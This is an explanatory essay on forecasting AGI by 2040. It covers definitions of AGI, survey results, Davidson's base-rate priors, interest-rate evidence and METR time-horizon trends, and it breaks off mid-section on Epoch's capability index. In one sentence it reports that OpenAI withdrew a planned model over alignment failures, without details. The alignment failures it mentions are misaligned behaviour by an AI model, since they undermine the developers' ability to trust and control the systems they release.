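# Forecasting AGI by 2040: AI progress in the 2020s, scaling and other paths

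## Defining the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the broad range of intellectual work that people do, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess. Forecasts of its arrival have shifted within a few years from the middle of the century towards the near term, with many central estimates now in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

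A forecast for 2040 estimates the probability that AGI exists by the end of that year, and how much of that probability depends on scaling rather than on a discovery nobody has made yet. Scaling means running the methods of the 2020s with more computing power and data. Making sensible estimates of both requires knowing roughly how today's systems work and what would count as AGI.

### How developers build a current AI system

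The leading systems are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Their training starts with pre-training, in which the network receives text (and often images and computer code) cut into small pieces and predicts the next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. After training on trillions of pieces, the network can continue almost any text plausibly and has picked up a great deal of knowledge and skill, but it is not yet very good at carrying out a job.

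Reinforcement learning comes next. Developers give the model tasks, such as a maths problem or a bug to fix, let it make many attempts, score them, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward signal, can come from an automatic check, a human rater or another model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists supplying this signal, along with generating and filtering pre-training data, among the work AI companies are close to handing over to AI.

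After training, people use the model, a stage called inference. The parameters usually stay fixed, but the model can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, call tools such as a search engine, read the results and continue. The more it writes, the more computation the task uses, and the better the result tends to be. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counts four drivers of recent progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, computation at inference, and the "scaffolding" software that turns a model into an agent. He judges that all four are still working.

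This whole recipe is the "current approach". A "different route" to AGI is one that needs a basic change to the recipe, such as a new architecture or a new way of learning.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Progress within the recipe has three main inputs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the hardware performs. Data includes the text for pre-training and the tasks for reinforcement learning. Algorithms are the features of the network's design and training that let developers get more from the same hardware and data.

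It is not obvious which input to AI progress matters most. In a 2023 survey for the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), AI researchers estimated how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Cheaper computation had the largest estimated effect and algorithmic progress one of the smallest, but the differences were fairly small. So many respondents chose exactly 0% or 100% that Grace, Stewart and colleagues suspected some had misread the question.

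Training compute is the number of operations that go into training one model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has since fallen by about a factor of three a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

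To illustrate their growth rates, suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, the developer spends 2.5 times as much, on hardware that delivers 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, which buys 3.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms also make each operation three times as effective, so effective compute is 11.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about 11 times the starting figure, which Genewein and colleagues round down to one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year.

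Uncertainty in the factors affects the total far more than the rounding does. The same paper cites another estimate that puts algorithmic gains at about six times a year instead of three. Using that estimate doubles the yearly growth factor and multiplies the ten-year total by about a thousand. Effective compute also doesn't measure ability. How much ability a tenfold increase adds is a separate empirical question, which researchers study using scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute.

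### What people mean by AGI

In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% answered that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small and defined AGI loosely, as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Earlier that year, the median expert on a standing panel gave 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Much of the difference between the two results comes from what each survey asked about.

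Most well-known forecasts use one of six definitions. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and, separately, about full automation of labour. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a "weakly general" definition, from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and a "general" one. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its own definition for its panel. AI Futures, a group that builds timeline models, uses "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which Sarma and colleagues summarise.

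| Target | Standard to meet | Scope | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Better than human workers, unaided | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour | Better than human workers, unaided | Every occupation | Cheaper than people |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Set scores on four tests | A Turing test, pronoun puzzles, school maths, one video game | None |
| Metaculus, "general" | A two-hour adversarial Turing test and other tests | Conversation, expert questions, robotics | None |
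| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour |
| TED-AI | At least equal to the best human professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated |

Some of these definitions are less closely tied to paid work than they look. The Metaculus criteria are bundles of tests, chosen because someone can check them. A system could do most office work but fail a Turing test because its developer had trained it never to pose as a human, while one that passed all four "weak" tests could be useless as an accountant. At the end of October 2025, forecasters on the site expected the weak version in October 2027 and the general one in June 2033, so the choice of question changed the forecast by more than five years.

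The panel's members forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. The Institute reworded an earlier report that had presented such predictions as plain probabilities, as a commenter under *Introducing LEAP* noted. The definition is also slightly inconsistent, because a footnote refers to beating top human performance, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

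The label HLMI has been used for two different targets. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people working in AI in 2012 and 2013, and the median answer for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing was 2040, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). They defined HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts' later definition requires it to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues rank TED-AI as a harder target than HLMI, but they use the older definition, and the ranking is doubtful under the newer one.

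### How the wording moves the date

Forecasts of AGI can depend heavily on how it is defined, even within a single survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others, in nearly the same words, when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the tasks and by 2116 for the occupations.

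This is strange, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the gap appears in survey after survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first survey in the series, put full automation 122 years away. The most recent survey, from December 2024, gave 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

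Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes but do not claim to know the answer. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who were asked when full automation would happen had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated (the most common answer was computer and mathematical jobs). Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. "Occupation" may also bring physical work to mind in a way that "task" does not.

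Or respondents may have answered a question about adoption, despite the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in both versions. Sarma and colleagues unintentionally give this explanation some support by describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. If professional analysts read the question that way, busy survey respondents probably did too.

Smaller changes to the question also affect forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could automate given shares of the tasks humans are paid to do. Raising the share from 90% to 99% doubled the median forecast from 25 years to 50. The format of a question can affect the answers as much as its content does. In the 2023 survey, respondents who named a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, while those who named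 a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

Forecasters should not average dates across definitions of AGI. It is safer to work out which definitions imply others and use those implications to bound the dates. If any system that meets one definition must also meet a second, then the second will be met no later than the first.

### Capability, deployment and economic change

"AGI arrives" can refer to any of three events. First, an AI system exists that could do the work, probably inside the company that built it. Later, firms deploy it to do the work. Later still, productivity, employment or growth shifts enough for statisticians to detect. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much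 as the Industrial Revolution did, concern the third event.

The lags can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. That is a weak guide to AI's lag, because software spreads faster than electric motors and capable AI might help with its own roll-out. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, economists expect some lag. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey with a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI finishes years of research in days. Even in that scenario, the economists expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force, compared with 61.9% at the time of the survey.

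*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that beliefs about AI capability differ far more between groups than beliefs about what would follow from it. More than half of the staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, think that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of what they now do at work, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is similarly strong. This is a good reason to forecast capability first, separately from its consequences.

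### A question that a judge could resolve

From here on, AGI means AI that can do most purely cognitive paid work at professional quality or better, at no greater cost than people. The deadline is 31 December 2040. The definition covers only the first of the three events, so a system that could do the work counts even if the law forbids its use.

AGI is an easier standard to meet than HLMI, because any machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people also counts as AGI. A consistent forecaster must therefore give AGI by 2040 at least the probability they give HLMI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's target requires higher quality and greater breadth but is more lenient on cost, so forecasts for it give only a rough lower bound. The Metaculus questions give no strict bound in either direction.

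"Most", "professional quality" and "cost" still leave room for argument. A version that a judge could settle might read:

> On 31 December 2040, will any AI system, or group of systems, be able to do more than half of purely cognitive paid work, measured by hours worked in the United States in 2025, at least as well as the median professional and at no greater cost?

The judge would count a task as purely cognitive if a person could do it remotely at a computer, and would exclude tasks where the customer specifically wants a human. The sample could come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did something similar on a smaller scale. It took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from that catalogue and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance from experienced workers.

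The sample should include long projects in proportion to the working hours they take up. Otherwise a system could pass by doing hour-long pieces of jobs it could not do in full. Graders should compare AI and human work without knowing which is which. The cost of using AI should include failed attempts and human checking. It should be compared with 2025 wages, adjusted for inflation, because AI could otherwise fail the test by driving wages down. Developers may keep their best systems private, so the judge should have a year after the deadline to gain access and gather evidence about what existed at the deadline.

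The cost limit can decide the outcome, though few readers would notice that clause. Suppose the judge draws 1,000 tasks, each standing for the same number of hours. The best system matches professionals on 640 of them, but on 150 of those it costs more than a person would. That leaves 490, or 49%, and the answer is no. If the limit were five times the cost of human labour, many of the 150 could count and the answer would probably be yes.

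The forecast must also state whether it assumes no deliberate slowdown. A slowdown is a real possibility. In *AI #188*, thezvi reported that OpenAI pulled its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model over alignment failures. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 30% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%. The 60% and 52.5% figures answer different questions, so comparing one person's conditional figure with another's overall figure can suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. The HLMI dates above are conditional in this way because they assume undisrupted science.

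### What "on track" can mean

Saying that AI is "on track" for AGI can mean that some measured trend, if it continued, would reach the target before the deadline. For example, suppose a measure must grow a thousandfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2040. That is about ten doublings in 14 years, so the measure is on track if it doubles about every 17 months or faster.

Mertens and colleagues found that on text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends persist, they project 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030. But they counted work as successful if it was of "minimally sufficient quality", and they included only tasks that a language model could attempt. Even if the projection is right, AGI could still be some way off,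 because it would also have to do professional-quality work, complete long projects and do both at a low enough cost.

To turn an on-track claim into a probability, a forecaster has to judge how likely the trend is to continue, and how likely it is that the end of the trend line is really the target. Trends can also speed up. In March 2025 Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026, and when he checked them in October 2026, he found that progress had been faster than those figures implied.

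## Setting a starting probability from history

A forecaster who begins with trends in current AI can reach an estimate that depends mostly on which trend they looked at first. They can guard against this by first choosing a starting probability, called a prior, using only general facts such as how long ambitious research projects tend to take. They then adjust it based on evidence about current systems.

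The best-known prior for AGI comes from Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that AGI still doesn't exist. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI by 2036. His AGI is somewhat harder to reach than the one defined above, because it must do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

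### Counting years as failed attempts

The simplest method uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days, and his answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AGI, we can treat each year of research as a trial that could have succeeded. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance of success by 2036.

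Davidson thinks this is much too high. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. It is also oddly sensitive to how long a trial lasts: the ten-year figure is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

His fix is to generalise the rule, so that the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (γ + n/α)

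Here n is the number of failures so far, and 1/γ is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of work as judged before it started. α determines how slowly failures lower that initial estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where γ is 2 and α is 1.

Davidson keeps α between 0.5 and 1 because other values have strange consequences. Suppose the first guess is 1 in 100 a year and 50 years then pass without success. With α at 1, the estimate falls to 1 in 150, which seems reasonable. With α at 0.1 it falls all the way to 1 in 600, and with α at 10 it falls only to 1 in 105.

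The first-trial probability matters far more, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson looks at 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached in a median of 75 years, but this sample is biased because it leaves out the failures. Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a figure below 1 in 130. Davidson settles on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central guess of 1 in 300, and describes all of these arguments as fairly weak.

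When α is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(γ + n + m − 1). For 2036, this is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. For the 2040 deadline, assuming no AGI by the end of 2026, there are 70 failures and 14 years to go, which gives 14/(300 + 70 + 13), or 3.7%. A first-trial probability of 1 in 100 would raise the 2040 figure to 7.7%, and 1 in 1,000 would lower it to 1.3%.

### Counting researchers and compute instead

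A year in which ten people work on AI should count for less than a year in which a hundred thousand do, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. If that total grows by the same percentage every year, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

He takes 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field, roughly the growth rate of the American research workforce between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in published papers. At that rate, each calendar year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a normal year. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159, which lowers the probability, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40, which raises it. The second effect is larger because the 300 in the denominator doesn't change. The result is 40/(300 +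 159 + 39), or 8%, about double the calendar-year figure. The same calculation for 2040 gives about 7%.

Davidson also counts trials in compute. Each time the record for compute spent on a single AI system rises by 1%, that is one trial. To put this on the same scale as research effort, he uses OpenAI's finding that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute.

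He then assumes that the price of compute falls a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that spending on the largest training run rises from about $5 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. These assumptions give a probability of 7% at the low end of spending and 13% at the high end. His central figure rises to 15% when he adds estimates based on the brain's computing power, some of which start the count much later.

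| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination, by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Weighted combination, by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The first three rows also give the chance of AGI by 2036. The central combination puts equal initial weight on the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest chance of arriving by 2020. Davidson also ran it assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, and the 2036 figure fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because 11 years were left instead of 16.

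One commenter under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, called the framework useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that nobody has to believe in the trials, since the formula can also be read as a spread of guesses about how much time, research or compute AGI will take in total. He argues that other reasonable spreads would give similar answers. That seems right, but the result still depends mostly on the first guess, and a reader who preferred 1 in 100 to 1 in 300 would have little reason to switch.

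### What the failed predictions show

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was badly wrong, and so were others. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed past predictions and found that forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. Sarma and colleagues, who report this finding, warn that the dataset was limited.

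If experts say "twenty years" regardless of how close AGI is, their predictions are no evidence of when it will arrive. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including current ones, but a much weaker reason to think AGI is far off. Simon misjudged the difficulty of the problem in 1965, but a forecaster who repeated his prediction every year would eventually be right.

By this formula, 64 years without AGI should lower the yearly chance only slightly, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that the failures so far can't by themselves justify going below about 5% for 2036, and that anyone with a lower estimate must have thought from the start that AGI would take centuries. Lowering the estimate further because earlier researchers were overoptimistic would mostly count the same failures twice.

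Recent forecasts don't fit the old pattern very well either. Sarma and colleagues note that the median Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven, whereas a receding horizon would have kept it roughly constant. The newer forecasts could still be wrong, but forecasters are at least reacting to some change.

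### Economic growth

A forecaster can also base a starting probability on economic history, but the result depends heavily on how far back they look. Income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. Someone who extrapolates that record will doubt that any technology is about to change it. But growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson cites several models fitted to the long-run history of world output that predict a large acceleration during this century.

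Economic growth is also an indirect guide to AGI as defined here, because AI could do most cognitive work long before growth became "explosive". The usual threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, which doubles the economy in under three years.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more accurate than those of commentators. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that these expectations should show up in long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which raises rates. Rates also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they again have less reason to save. Share prices are harder to interpret because expectations of fast growth and of extinction push them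 in different directions.

In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance that money stops mattering + (γ × growth rate)

where γ now stands for how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and γ at 1, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Real investors are uncertain, which makes the signal much fainter. Suppose a 30-year inflation-protected bond would normally yield 1%, but investors come to believe there is a 50% chance that, before it pays out, AI will have either ended humanity or made everyone so rich that the payment is worthless to them. The bond is now worth half as much, which raises its yield to about 3.4%. At a 10% chance, the yield would be about 1.4%, an increase nobody could distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

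When Chow and colleagues first published the argument as an online post, 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. They tested whether rates track growth by comparing inflation-linked bond yields with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and extended the data with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Higher real rates went with higher growth. But the world economy has never grown at close to 30% a year, so applying the relationship to transformative AI is a long extrapolation.

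Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also challenges the theory, arguing that "economic growth" can mean different things. If AI makes possible things that no money can buy today, such as decades of extra healthy life, people might value a future dollar more than the model assumes and keep saving. People who think AI might make them rich but might also take their job could also save more as a precaution.

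One complication would strengthen the test. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households whose share of future AI labour depends on their wealth when the technology arrives. In that model, expecting transformative AI pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for wealth. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors weren't expecting transformative AI.

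Another approach is to measure how bond yields react to AI news. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US Treasury yields around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. Under their model, investors responded to each release either by expecting slower growth or by lowering the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.13 percentage points. The model can't separate the good extreme from the bad one, since money stops mattering in both.

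It would be odd if impressive new models made investors expect less from AI, and there are other reasons to be cautious about that interpretation. Fifteen dates is a small sample for a market that reacts to many kinds of news, and yields began falling before the releases, though some outsiders had early access to the models. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron also question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations.

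The argument began with the observation that long-term real interest rates were low, but by 2026 they had risen. In May, the market's implied real rate for the five years starting in 2031 was about 2%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets and growth* that real borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, with 30-year real yields in the United States near an 18-year high.

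That doesn't mean markets now expect transformative AI. Real yields were about this high 18 years earlier, when hardly any investors were thinking about AGI. Robertson links the rise to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments, and a Reuters column adds inflation from higher oil prices. Heavy borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up even if investors expect only a profitable product. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how far AI will raise the natural rate of interest, with only modest changes under discussion.

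Suppose that the real interest rate in 2026 would be 1% without AI, and that the entire extra percentage point reflects a belief that money might stop mattering because of utopia or extinction. That implies a chance of roughly 1% a year, or at most about 13% over the 14 years to the end of 2040. The true figure is probably lower, because other things clearly explain part of the rise. AGI could also arrive without causing utopia or extinction. Interest rates are therefore mild evidence against an imminent economic explosion, but very little evidence about whether AI will be able to do most cognitive work by 2040.

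### How much the prior should still count

A reasonable starting probability for AGI by the end of 2040 is between 4% and 10%. The calendar-year and researcher versions give about 4% and 7%, and the definition used here is a bit easier to meet than Davidson's. Including compute would give a higher probability, but a forecaster who also plans to use compute trends as evidence should leave it out of the prior to avoid counting the same growth twice.

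Bayes' rule is the standard way to update the prior on direct evidence. It converts the prior to odds and multiplies them by how many times likelier the evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2040 than if it weren't. A prior of 7% is odds of about 0.075 to 1. If the abilities of 2026 systems are 20 times likelier in a world that gets AGI by 2040, the odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. With the same evidence, a prior of 4% leads to 45% and a prior of 15% to 78%, so the starting point still matters a good deal. If the evidence were 200 times likelier, those two priors would lead to 89% and 97%, and the choice between them would matter little.

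Nobody can measure that factor, and 20 is only an illustration. But it should be well above 1, because the person who went into isolation in 1956 doesn't know that machines can hold a conversation, write software or, as Mertens and colleagues found, complete most 90-minute text tasks to a minimal standard. Davidson says the framework is less useful when someone can measure progress towards the goal directly, and that using it to predict the next iPhone's release makes no sense when Apple has already announced the date.

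AGI has no announced date, and the available measures cover only part of the work needed to reach it. The prior matters more where those measures are missing. If AGI needs an ability that no benchmark tracks, a forecaster has to rely mostly on the rate at which research fields have solved problems of that kind.

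## Extrapolating measured capabilities

Tests of current systems are the most direct evidence for updating that starting probability. Plotting test scores against time and extending the line rarely works for long, because scores can't go above 100% and AI systems now get close to that very quickly on a new test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that each test also measures something different, so the scores can't be joined into one long trend.

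### How quickly hard tests fall

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original maths problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest, research-level set. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the set, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. Such errors can make progress seem to stall, since a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong.

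Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test puts an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. The best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

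In April 2026, nobody could have extrapolated the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because they were still close to zero. Scores can also rise from 1% to 99% without a jump in ability. If the problems in a test are all about equally hard, a series of models that improves steadily will fail nearly all the problems for years and then pass nearly all of them within months.

To avoid the ceiling, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people, and Epoch combines many overlapping tests into one score.

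### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. It isn't how long the model can work. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

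The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than a day. To time them, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead.

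Each model then attempts each task several times, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

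Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That makes k about 0.6, a curve so flat that tasks have to be ten times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. Extending the curve to 99% gives a task length of about 20 seconds, but that estimate is too unreliable to use. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

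A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

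The 50% horizon has grown from a few minutes to about a working week in three and a half years.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
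| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | None reported |

The first four rows come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figure for Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to 4.9. The GPT-4 to GPT-5 figures predate that correction.

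By the spring of 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, METR researchers introduced harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes second-hand from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. It is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline number.

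The 80% horizons are much shorter, and they jump at a different point. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, which many took as a sign of acceleration, but the 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. It then jumped to 3 hours 6 minutes with Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives 4 hours.) A single jump at a single success rate is therefore mostly noise.

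### How fast the horizon doubles

METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (196 days) since 2019. In the January 2026 update, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In the November update, it is reportedly 3.6 months. Compounded over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

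Some of the speed-up came from changing the tasks. For much the same models, METR's older suite gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, and the newer one gave 89 days. The newer suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

I don't think the speed-up is entirely an artefact, though, because later results have continued to exceed the slower trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the pace from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours, or about half a working week, by the end of 2026.

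The choice of curve also matters. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fit much better than the other two. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the early data would lead to wildly different ceilings. Those are sensible reasons not to fit one, but they aren't evidence against a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data could fit a trend that levels off at 500 hours about as well as one that never does.

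### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's answer to saturation is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

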